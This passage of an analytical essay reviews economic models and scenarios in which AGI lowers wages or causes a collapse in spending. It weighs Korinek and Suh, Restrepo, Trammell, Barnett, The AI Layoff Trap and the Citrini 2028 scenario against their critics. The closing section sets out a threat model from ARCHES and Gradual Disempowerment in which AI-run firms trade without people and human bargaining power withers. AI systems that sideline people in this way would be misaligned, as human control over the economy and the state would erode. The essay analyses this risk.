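The share of tasks that machines must take over before wages collapse rises as people save and invest, because capital becomes more plentiful and labour scarcer by comparison. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If some tasks always remain for people, the result depends on how fast the remaining share shrinks. With the values in their simulations, wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until the human share of tasks is shrinking by 9 per cent a year. Between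 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but more slowly, and above 18 per cent they collapse.

Their simulations follow four paths:

- **Business as usual.** The human share of tasks shrinks by 1 per cent a year and never reaches zero. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages roughly keep up.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise a little and then collapse before machines can do everything. Output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year.
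- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over most tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough new capital exists to make people scarce again.

The five- and twenty-year figures come from a guess that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence of when AGI will arrive.

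Korinek and Suh's equations and starting values give an initial wage of 1.40. The wage after the collapse is 0.5, a little over a third of that. Such a fall would be a disaster for people with mortgages, but in a rich country a third of the average wage is still well above what it costs to stay alive. The model contains no subsistence level, so it doesn't show wages falling below the cost of living.

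Korinek and Suh also change the model by adding a scarce input such as minerals, which receives a tenth of national income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. If AI automates research as well, technology improves so quickly that wages rise rapidly again. Both effects seem likely, but Korinek and Suh do not combine them, so the model does not show which would be stronger. A shrinking group of the most skilled workers may also earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls.

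A government could slow automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the highest wage growth would start slowing it in year 14, and wages would then keep growing. The country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

Later models differ mainly in how long human labour stays scarce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy approaching full automation. Labour income tends towards collapse as fewer tasks need a person, but growth in capital and technology that makes people more productive can hold it up. Physical work may also delay the fall. Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) quotes a model in which AI takes over mental work first and people move into physical work. In the model's main simulation, wages rise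 and then fall.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical tasks need so much computing power that labour's share of income holds up for decades and reaches zero only by year 100. That date depends heavily on how fast the supply of computing power is assumed to grow. In the paper's example, the supply has to grow a hundred-million-fold before machines can do all the physical work, which takes roughly 92 years at the assumed rate of about 22 per cent a year. If the supply doubled every year, the same growth would take 27 years.

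### What past wages can tell us

Economists have long used the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms swap one input for another. At an elasticity of 3, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of AI makes firms use 3 per cent fewer workers per unit of AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if the elasticity exceeds 1/α, where α is capital's exponent in the formula for output. With the exponent of one third used in the first example above, that threshold is 3. Existing estimates are below the threshold, so in the paper's main case AI raises wages even as it shifts income towards capital.

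Those estimates come from economies in which production still required human workers. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers, the elasticity of substitution would be infinite, and wages would fall in this model too. The estimates are a good reason to doubt that AI will lower average wages while it resembles earlier technology, but they are little help in predicting how AGI would affect wages.

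The same problem limits the finding by Autor and Kausik that a lower labour share would raise wages. Their theory has a hump in it, like Korinek and Suh's. For a given amount of capital per worker, some labour share produces the highest wage. Above that share, more automation adds so much output that workers gain from a smaller slice of it. Below it they lose, and if the share reaches zero with capital per worker unchanged, so does the wage. Even if today's economies are on the favourable side of the hump, AGI could carry them over it. (Wages survive a share of zero in Restrepo's model only because computing power per person grows without limit.)

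For the United States, Autor and Kausik estimate that cutting the labour share by 1 per cent of its value raises wages by 2.4 per cent. One reason to distrust this figure is that it depends on the units used to measure capital, and a real effect on wages should not. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work. Their numbers imply American capital of very roughly $200 per hour worked, which has a positive logarithm. If the same amount is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, its logarithm is negative and the main term in the estimate changes sign.

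### Two arguments that wages need not fall

Restrepo's claim that average wages end up higher after AGI rests on a thought experiment. Suppose a small group of typical workers left the AGI economy and set up a zone where they worked as people did before AGI. Under constant returns, they would produce as much as they earned before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't increase total output. The workers must therefore earn at least as much now as they did before AGI.

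The argument concerns workers as a group, so people with a particular skill can still end up much worse off. If the supply of computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects total wages to rise steadily. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by what AI can do, people's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

As Restrepo says, the argument also fails if production needs anything scarce besides people and computing power, because the people in the zone would have to compete for it. Ordinary capital is enough to cause this problem. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, the return on capital roughly triples after the collapse, so the workers in the zone would owe more in rent for their old equipment than they could produce with it.

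This largely explains why the two models seem to disagree. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy where human skill is the only scarce resource. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages never fall below what people would earn if machines could do nothing. But people today earn far more than that because they have so much equipment to work with, and they can lose that advantage.

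Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, sets out more generally the conditions under which wages rise. He assumes that machines can produce everything people consume, that capital has become very plentiful, and that there is only one kind of labour and one kind of capital. The outcome then depends on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or there is still some benefit in having both, and on how output changes if the number of people and machines doubles.

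| If people and machines double | People still add something different | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages could go either way | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages could go either way |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Even a slight difference between people and machines can greatly affect wages. In one of Trammell's formulas, with human labour set at 1, the wage equals 1 plus the square root of the effective amount of capital. When capital grows from 1 to 10,000, the wage rises from 2 to 101, while labour's share of income falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

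Trammell thinks many people conclude too quickly that no one would pay a decent wage for a job a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can power a day's skilled work, electricity has become very valuable, and its price may rise a long way. For wages to fall reliably, each extra robot must also leave everyone else with less to work with. Trammell regards this crowding as a weak force for now, because payments for natural resources make up only a small part of national income.

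He also describes how wages can fall without crowding. Capital can go into tools that people use or into machines that work alone. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, investors move their money out of the tools, and wages can fall towards zero.

Trammell has a sharper objection to Korinek and Suh's simulations. A formula that fits today's economy can be turned into one with perfect substitutes in many ways, and each gives a different final wage. Trammell writes that he checked with Korinek, and that there was no particular justification for the one they chose. If he is right, the fall to about a third of the original wage depends on an arbitrary choice, and we can learn very little from its size. The threshold and the race remain useful ideas.

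### Barnett's argument, step by step

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI tries to get from AGI to wages below subsistence, which goes further than Korinek and Suh's simulations.

He first assumes that AGI can replace people in every task, including any new ones. Building more AGIs then has the same effect as adding workers, and if nothing else changes, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Korinek and Stiglitz reach the same result. If people kept some special value at work, this step of the argument would fail, as the middle column of Trammell's table shows.

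Barnett then argues that AGIs could multiply faster than the capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and many permits. Wages could plausibly fall soon after AGI for this reason. But Barnett warns that this argument could mislead, because AGIs could also build railways and invent things.

Barnett therefore considers what happens when everything grows together. If we could copy the whole Earth, the two planets would produce twice as much as one, and wages would stay the same. But we can't copy the land, so doubling the workers and the equipment less than doubles output, and wages fall. Barnett points out that this was normal for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

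Innovation ended that condition, and Barnett accepts that AGI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years, but he argues that innovation must eventually stop. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This argument is convincing about the very distant future but has almost no bearing on the next hundred years, over which growth of 1 per cent a year would not even triple productivity. Barnett says that we are still far from the physical limits. His guesses about wages within 20 and 100 years therefore need other support, and the best he offers is the claim that AGIs would multiply faster than capital. In the example with land, if the number of machines doubled every two years and capital kept pace, wages would fall unless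 productivity grew by about 6 per cent a year. Few countries have sustained that rate for long, but machines that could do research might make it possible.

Barnett's last step is to explain why wages could fall below subsistence and stay there. In an economy with only human workers, starvation reduces the number of workers, and the shortage pushes wages back up. With AGIs, there would be no such shortage, because machines could replace people who died or stopped working. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AGI. Barnett thinks this could be less than the cost of feeding a person, since an AGI would not get tired or lose concentration.

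This part of the argument seems right if the earlier steps are. It also limits how reassuring economic history is, because even the near-subsistence wages paid before the Industrial Revolution had to be high enough to keep a workforce alive.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage could let people keep good jobs however capable AI becomes. An example with invented prices shows what does and doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

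In an hour, a machine can write 20 legal letters or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one letter or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two letters for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a letter. Both sides therefore gain if the person cooks, the machine writes, and they trade.

The person's wage depends on the price of an hour of machine time. If anyone can rent a machine for 10p an hour, a meal cooked by machine costs 1p in machine time, and nobody will pay the person more than about 2p an hour. If machines are so scarce that an hour costs £100, the same meal costs £10 in machine time, and the person can earn up to £20 an hour. Comparative advantage determines who cooks in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the cook's wage will cover the cost of living.

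Smith's claim was more careful than the headline suggests. He later stressed on his blog Noahpinion that good jobs were a possibility, and that one reason to expect them would be a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. The example of the £100 machine hour assumes a limit of this kind. Such limits could exist, and governments could impose them deliberately. But a shortage of computing power will support wages only while it lasts, and companies have a strong incentive to end it. A general shortage of land or energy would not help, since people need both.

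*On Comparative Advantage & AGI* argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee people enough to live on, using a present-day example. About 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone. According to the essay, the disagreement is nearly always about how capable and cheap AI will become, and people who agree on that tend to agree on the economics.

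### Work that people want from people

Korinek and Suh also model a preference for human workers, like the one Imas describes. In this version of the model, society chooses to keep some "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after machines could do every job.

A fairly mild preference for human company among the rich could keep average wages from collapsing, which is a good reason to doubt the most pessimistic models. In the first example, once labour and capital had both grown eightfold, the million workers could earn their old £30,000 each if a twelfth of national income were spent on human services. If the economy grew to a hundred times its original size, two thirds of 1 per cent would be enough.

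A preference for human work doesn't guarantee an income for everyone. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* compares people with horses, which owners still keep largely for pleasure. But the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe. The money spent on human work might also go to a few famous performers and leave most people with nothing.

The preference itself could fade. Korinek and Suh mention that people may find it hard to defend human judges if AI judges are clearly fairer. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents probably wouldn't. But patients mainly want to get well, while people who go to a concert or a football match may care much more about who is performing.

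### Cheaper goods and dearer land

If AI does everything cheaply, prices should fall, and people might live well on a small wage. The models already partly account for this. In Korinek and Stiglitz's equation, a wage is an amount of goods, so halving it halves what a worker can buy, whatever happens to prices in pounds.

But the models usually have only one kind of good, and real households buy several. Suppose a worker's yearly pay falls from £30,000 to £15,000 while AI cuts the price of food by three quarters. If she used to spend £6,000 on food, the same food now costs £1,500, or 10% of her pay instead of 20%. If her rent rises from £12,000 to £14,000 because companies want the land, though, food and rent together cost £15,500, which is more than she earns.

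AI is likely to cut the price of things whose main cost is labour, such as legal advice or a restaurant meal. It is less able to cut the prices of land and energy, and could raise them by using so much of both. Barnett describes an extreme case in which machines occupy so much land that food becomes expensive. Long before that, a worker who owned her home would be much safer than one who rented. Restrepo notes that if AGI did make land scarcer, the combined total of wages and land rents would still rise. That would help people who own land, but a tenant would need another source of income.

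## Models and scenarios of a collapse in spending

In the models above, wages can fall a long way, but somebody always buys what the economy produces. A second argument for economic disaster starts from the fact that workers are also customers. When firms replace staff with AI, the people they lay off buy less, other firms lose sales, and those firms cut staff too. A waiter could then lose his job even though no machine can do it, because the office workers who used to eat at his restaurant can no longer afford to.

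### Why firms might lay off their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why employers might keep laying off workers even if they can foresee a collapse in spending. It attributes this to a demand externality, the loss of sales that one firm's layoffs impose on other firms.

Their model has *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm starts with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks, α, to hand over to AI. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves

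*s* = *w* − *c*

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. The cost of fitting AI into the next task is *k*α, which rises as they go on.

A laid-off worker loses *w* but gets back a fraction η of it from a new job or from benefits. She would have spent a fraction λ of the rest on the product these firms sell. Each automated task therefore cuts their combined sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Sales are split equally among the *N* firms, so the firm that laid her off loses only ℓ/*N*. It goes on automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers the cost of fitting the AI plus its own share of the lost sales, which happens at α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the owners of all the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

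If *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1, then *s* is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With very many firms, ℓ/*N* is close to zero, so each firm automates about 70 per cent of its tasks. The owners would make the most money if each firm automated only 35 per cent.

For example, if the wage is £100 a day, AI saves a firm £70 on a task halfway up the order of difficulty and costs £50 to fit, so the firm gains £20. The worker's lost spending costs all the firms together £35 in sales, which leaves them £15 worse off as a group. But if there are a hundred firms, the one that fits the AI loses only 35p in sales.

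A firm that held back from automating would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. Automating 70 per cent of tasks is therefore a dominant strategy, the most profitable choice whatever the other firms do. Firms can't solve this by talking to each other, because each one gains by breaking a promise of restraint even if all the others keep theirs.

The table shows the results per task per day, on the further assumption that customers from outside the sector spend £80.

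| | No automation | 35 per cent automated | 70 per cent automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £130 | £118 | £106 |
| Costs | £100 | £82 | £76 |
| Owners' profit | £30 | £36 | £30 |
| Workers' income | £100 | £76 | £51 |

With these numbers, competition wipes out everything the owners gained from AI, and workers lose about half their income.

The fall in sales is less like a slump than it looks, because each firm makes and sells the same quantity of goods in all three columns and only the price falls. Customers gain what firms lose from the lower price, but the paper's totals of profits and pay leave out that gain. When they discuss more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly accept that money totals understate how much people can buy.

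The model also has no downward spiral. A firm's best choice doesn't depend on how much its customers are spending, so lost sales never lead to a second round of layoffs. The paper explains why lost sales wouldn't stop firms from laying off workers. A spiral would require firms that respond to weak sales by making less and employing fewer people, as real firms do in a recession.

The gap between 35 and 70 per cent also doesn't measure the harm to workers. If fitting AI cost almost nothing, the owners' best rate and the competitive rate would both be 100 per cent, so there would be no gap, yet workers' income would fall to £30. Owners do worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI saved £20 per task and cost nothing to fit, two or more competing firms would automate everything and end up £15 per task poorer than if none of them had.

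### Why only a tax changes the decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies and find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. In the example, the tax would be about £35 a day, the loss each layoff imposes on other firms. This cuts the saving from £70 to £35, and firms stop automating at 35 per cent.

A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates, because a firm that keeps 70 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A universal basic income doesn't either, since everyone gets the same payment however many people a firm lays off. Giving workers a share of the profits helps slightly. With seven firms, competition pushes the automation rate 30 percentage points above the rate that is best for owners, and giving workers all the profits would narrow that gap only to 26 points. If half the firms in a large market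 made a pact to limit automation, the members would still automate about 53 per cent of their tasks, and each of them would gain by leaving.

The abstract also lists retraining among the policies that can't remove the problem, but this doesn't follow from the model. If displaced workers recovered all their lost pay, η would be 1, ℓ would be zero and the gap would disappear. If they ended up in better jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of pay. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about labour markets rather than a result of the model.

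The result on basic income is that the payments would not slow layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the payments would raise the minimum standard of living, and they warn against treating the result as a judgment on every design of basic income. For anyone worried about hunger, that minimum matters more than the pace of automation. A campaigner for basic income, writing in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*, accepts the paper's core idea but disputes its conclusion about basic income.

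The tax has practical problems. An official would have to work out how many tasks a firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad if only one country charged the tax. It is also unclear whether governments would want to tax automation at all.

### Does the money really disappear?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions. If wages can fall, AI saves firms less money and they automate less, but still more than is good for them as a group. In the extreme case automation stops, but only because wages have fallen almost to the price of AI. New firms entering the market can increase the excess automation, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. More productive AI increases it too, because each firm automates more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, though none succeeds because they all do the same.

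In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend part of their profits on it, the gap narrows but doesn't close.

The assumption of a single sector is a bigger problem. The paper argues that it makes the result conservative, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in all the others. They do, but money that leaves a sector is still in the economy. In the example, a firm pays £30 a day for AI to do a task. The AI company spends some of this on electricity, chips and salaries. The money spent on installing the AI also becomes somebody's income, and lower prices leave customers with more to spend elsewhere. In the model, none of this money returns as spending. A model of the whole economy would have to track whether it was spent or left idle.

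*The AI Layoff Trap* makes a good case that competition won't stop a fall in spending once layoffs start to cause one, but it assumes that layoffs will cause the fall.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They suggest looking for profits that shrink while layoffs spread, particularly in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support. This test is useful but not decisive, because ordinary price competition can also reduce profits once every firm has bought the same tool.

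### The Citrini scenario

The spiral that is missing from this model is the whole plot of Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026). The investment research firm published it on 22 February with Alap Shah, in the form of a memo written in June 2028 that looks back on a crash. The story runs roughly as follows:

1. **Software.** Companies use AI to build programs they used to rent, so software suppliers have to cut their prices. Customers who lay off 15 per cent of their staff also cancel 15 per cent of their licences. The suppliers then lay off staff themselves and spend the savings on AI.
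2. **Middlemen.** AI assistants compare prices before every purchase. Delivery apps, insurers and card companies, which had profited from customers' habits and impatience, lose income.
3. **Pay.** Laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager on $180,000 becomes an Uber driver on $45,000, and people like her push down pay for the drivers already there.
4. **Spending.** The top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3 or 4 per cent. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. By the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.
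5. **Private credit.** Investment funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have lent heavily to software firms. The firms default, and some of the losses land on life insurers that hold the loans.
6. **Mortgages.** Homeowners with excellent credit records can no longer count on the salaries they borrowed against. House prices in San Francisco drop 11 per cent in a year and missed payments rise, though they remain well below the level of 2008.

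In Citrini Research's scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent by the end of June 2028, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. Struggling companies buy more AI, which lets them lay off more people, in what Citrini calls "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, by contrast, builders who have built too many houses stop, interest rates fall, and building starts again.

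The memo opens with the words "a scenario, not a prediction". Its stated purpose is to prepare readers for "left tail risks", which are unlikely but very bad outcomes. Citrini's own view was much more optimistic, and nearly four months later Citrini (2026), in *Macro Memo*, was still "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and shares.

Even if every step came true, the headline figures would describe a severe recession, not mass harm.

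### One bad Monday

The essay came out on a Sunday. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by 1.7 per cent and the S&P 500 by 1 per cent, according to Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026). The tariffs named in that headline are another possible cause. Shares in three software firms, Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, each fell by more than 9 per cent and IBM's fell by 13 per cent, according to Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

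The essay probably had some effect, because the losses were concentrated in the industries it described, as Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) pointed out. IBM is a doubtful example, because Noah Smith's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Noahpinion) links IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language.

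Smith found it hard to believe that no analyst of Visa or Mastercard had thought about AI until a blogger mentioned those companies. He attributed the fall in share prices to fear among traders. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared it to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He thought that the American public in 1938 and investors in 2026 were both already on edge. A fall in share prices after an essay with no new facts is evidence that investors were nervous, but it is little evidence about the economy of 2028.

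### Replies about speed

Several critics mainly dispute the dates. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded two days after publication with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year and that daily use of AI at work looked stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Citadel Securities also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than the world was using. If demand pushed the price of that power above the cost of human labour, firms would stop replacing people.

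In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, gives a historical example of slow adoption. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. In *Contra Citrini7*, Loeber also stresses that institutions change slowly, though he gives the scenario a small chance of coming true. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) adds that half of the workforce is in fields like healthcare and construction, and that a hospital can't replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review.

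These are good reasons to doubt that any of this will happen by June 2028, but they don't show that the spiral is impossible. Someone who found it convincing could predict it for ten years later. The figures on job advertisements and AI use describe early 2026 and become weaker evidence as AI improves. A shortage of computing power might not last either.

A slower version of the scenario would also be milder, because more of the people laid off would find other work before the next round of layoffs. η would then be higher, and each layoff would remove less spending.

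### Replies about the mechanism

In Citrini's memo, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its staff lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the staff did, and nobody else makes up the difference.

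Citrini calls the missing money "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht objects that Ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone. Citadel Securities similarly argues that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must also rise.

This is a sound objection to Ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out a slump. When customers stop buying, firms produce less, and the accounts balance at a lower level of output, as they did throughout the Great Depression. Output also falls in Citrini's story once the recession starts.

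Krugman goes further and explains who would spend more. If AI makes firms much more productive, prices fall, and everyone whose income hasn't fallen can buy more. He could think of no case in which technology caused a general crisis by disrupting an industry. He points out that the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

Krugman allows one exception, which is that if the losers were deep in debt, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence that the losers are that indebted. But the exception deserves more attention than the single line he gives it, because Citrini's last two steps are about debt, and falling prices make debts harder to repay, since the amount a borrower owes, say $800,000, doesn't fall with them.

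In Citrini's scenario, a typical borrower who loses her job after house prices fall 11 per cent can still sell her house and repay the bank. She made a 20 per cent down payment, so on a house that cost $1 million she owes at most $800,000, and the house is now worth $890,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, makes this objection in general terms, arguing that prices would have to fall a long way before such loans went bad. A wave of forced sales could push prices down that far, but Citrini's memo stops short of one.

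The next reply is that money owners save can pay for data centres, which create work for builders and electricians. Citadel Securities put spending on AI equipment and buildings at $650 billion a year, about 2 per cent of American output. A week earlier, its strategist had argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) that this boom was more likely to cause inflation than a slump. Albrecht adds that Citrini's scenario requires consumers to stop spending while AI investment booms, although companies have little reason to invest in AI unless somebody can afford what it makes.

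Citrini partly answers this in its memo, where most firms pay for AI out of their wage bill, so weak sales don't make them cut back on it. That explains why they would go on buying AI, but not where the AI suppliers' income goes. The more serious worry is timing. Building supports total spending while it lasts, but if it slowed while workers were still short of money and owners were still saving most of their profits, the economy could be left with too few buyers.

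The central bank would then be expected to cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. Gerard MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, noted that the Federal Reserve still had room to cut. Rate cuts stop working in a liquidity trap, when rates are already so low that people hold cash instead of spending or investing it. Tyler Cowen argues in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that a trap requires miserable investment prospects, whereas rapid progress in AI would give people plenty of new things to buy and invest in. In Citrini's scenario, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds drops only to 3.2 per cent before the recession, which suggests the central bank would have had room to cut rates early.

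Mowshowitz doubts that rate cuts would be enough and proposes that the government create money and send it to households. Doing this during the pandemic helped cause inflation because people had more money while the economy was producing less. In Citrini's scenario, the economy can produce much more than before, so there would be more goods for households to buy with the extra money. Mowshowitz thinks voters would insist on these payments if they were really in charge.

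In a forum discussion of the scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one commenter distinguished between what the Fed can do and what it will do. Even if the authorities have a 95 per cent chance of getting it right, the scenario is about the other 5 per cent. Another commenter, replying to Mowshowitz, asked whether companies might move their profits to tax havens, which is harder to do with wages.

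Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of human labour, no response from government, almost no new investment and unlimited computing power. These conditions are more reasonable for a slump that never ends, but they are too demanding for one of the size Citrini describes. Smith notes that unemployment above 10 per cent would match the Great Recession, which happened without machines replacing workers.

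On the whole, the critics make the stronger argument about total spending. A permanent shortage of buyers would require owners to keep saving money that nobody wants to borrow, and governments to keep ignoring a problem they know how to treat. A bad recession that starts with indebted professionals and software loans is easier to imagine, and Krugman's exception allows for one.

These replies concern how much an economy spends, but mass harm also depends on who has the money. In the imaginary country of ten people, the owner of the machines could spend her whole income of 333 on bigger machines and a yacht. All goods would be sold, and the nine workers still couldn't pay for their food. Cowen grants that the economy would keep going "whether or not the resulting distribution pleases your sense of morality". He also expects prices to fall until most people can afford a great deal, because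 AI companies have to sell to somebody, but that doesn't follow if their main customers are other companies and the rich. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a milder version of the worry from the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who pointed to a period of British industrialisation when output per person rose and wages stagnated, which didn't require a collapse in demand.

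### Dear AI and cheap AI

Where the $30 million goes depends heavily on what AI costs, and Rajan describes two possible futures. In one, a few AI companies pull ahead of their competitors and charge high prices. Customers pay these prices because AI still lets them cut staff. Nearly all the gains go to the AI companies' shareholders and their few employees. Laid-off office workers look for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, and pay in those jobs falls. Plumbers and masons are affected later, when robots improve or enough office workers retrain.

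In the other future, the leading AI systems are so similar that no AI company can charge much. Many office workers may still lose their jobs, but firms that use AI can cut their prices and sell more, which creates jobs elsewhere, and people's savings buy more. Rajan thinks current trends make this future more likely. He suggests that governments could make it more likely still by regulating AI prices, or by refusing to protect AI companies from those who copy their models.

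Mowshowitz also expects AI to be cheap. He writes that a firm that replaces $100 of labour with $70 of AI will not pay $70 for more than a month or two, and that the price will soon be $7 and then 70 cents. He also thinks an AI assistant good enough to find its user the cheapest insurance could find a cheaper AI assistant.

Rajan's point is about competition between the firms that sell AI, so it need not conflict with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's finding that competition between the firms that use AI makes the trap worse. In their model, a lower price for AI raises the rate of automation under competition and the rate that would be best for owners by the same amount, as long as neither has reached 100 per cent. The gap between the two rates stays the same. Cheaper AI therefore spreads the gains more widely, but more people lose their jobs.

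Expensive AI carries its own financial risk. Rajan expects that if one company won a near monopoly, governments would cut into its profits. The company would then have trouble repaying the huge debts it had taken on to win that position, and he asks whether a financial crisis would follow.

### What a scenario is good for

Scenarios can expose overlooked connections, and the most useful passage in Citrini's memo may be the one on life insurers. Fund managers had told investors that private credit was safe because the lenders had "permanent capital", money that nobody could withdraw in a panic. Citrini points out that some of this money came from ordinary households' annuities, and that regulators may force insurers to sell assets or raise capital when the loans go bad. Rajan thinks the scenario is too pessimistic in some respects, but values it for making people think about what they would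 do if things went wrong.

A scenario can also include dated figures to check against later data. Citrini's scenario has 487,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in a single week in the third quarter of 2027, mostly from office workers. If claims are low and steady at the end of that quarter, the scenario is wrong or its events are happening later than it describes.

A scenario can't establish how likely its outcome is. The story above has six steps. If each had a 70 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be about 12 per cent. A seventh step with the same odds would lower that to about 8 per cent. Adding detail can only make a story less likely, yet it usually makes it more convincing. Citrini's invented headlines read like data because they carry the names of Bloomberg and Reuters and include exact figures, but those figures are also invented.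 Albrecht calls the essay a "very vivid first link in the chain" that never gets to the second. Smith objects that Citrini gives no explicit model, so readers can't tell which assumptions produce the crash.

A deep recession caused by AI could start in some other way, so critics should not infer from the low probability of this exact scenario that such a recession is unlikely. Some precautions also don't depend on the odds. For example, an insurance regulator can find out how much software debt life insurers hold without first deciding whether to believe the rest of the memo.

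## Would governments support people whose work is not needed?

In the imaginary country of ten people, a 25 per cent tax on the owner of the machines left every worker better off than before. The same remedy could work in most of the models in which wages collapse, because output grows even as pay falls. But the tax helps only if a government collects it, hands out the money and keeps doing so for decades.

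### The case that support would wither

Andrew Critch and David Krueger described an early version of this worry in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which lists the "economic displacement of humans" as a risk. They imagine mining, drilling and manufacturing companies that AI runs without any people. These companies trade with one another until the economy can grow without human workers or customers. People then have nothing to offer the companies, and so can't bargain over the resources the companies use up or the waste they produce. Critch and Krueger call an economy in which machines do most of the trading bleak, but not yet a threat to human survival. In their view, it becomes a threat if nobody can stop it and its leading companies don't provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance.

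Governments hardly appear in this story. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why governments might not step in. Both works rely on four premises:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.
2. AI removes that need.
3. Support then withers.
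4. The people who lose it can't force the government to restore it.

As evidence for the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues point to mass schooling and wider voting rights, which they trace partly to the state's need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. Drago and Laine argue more bluntly that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in money and can affect who stays in power.

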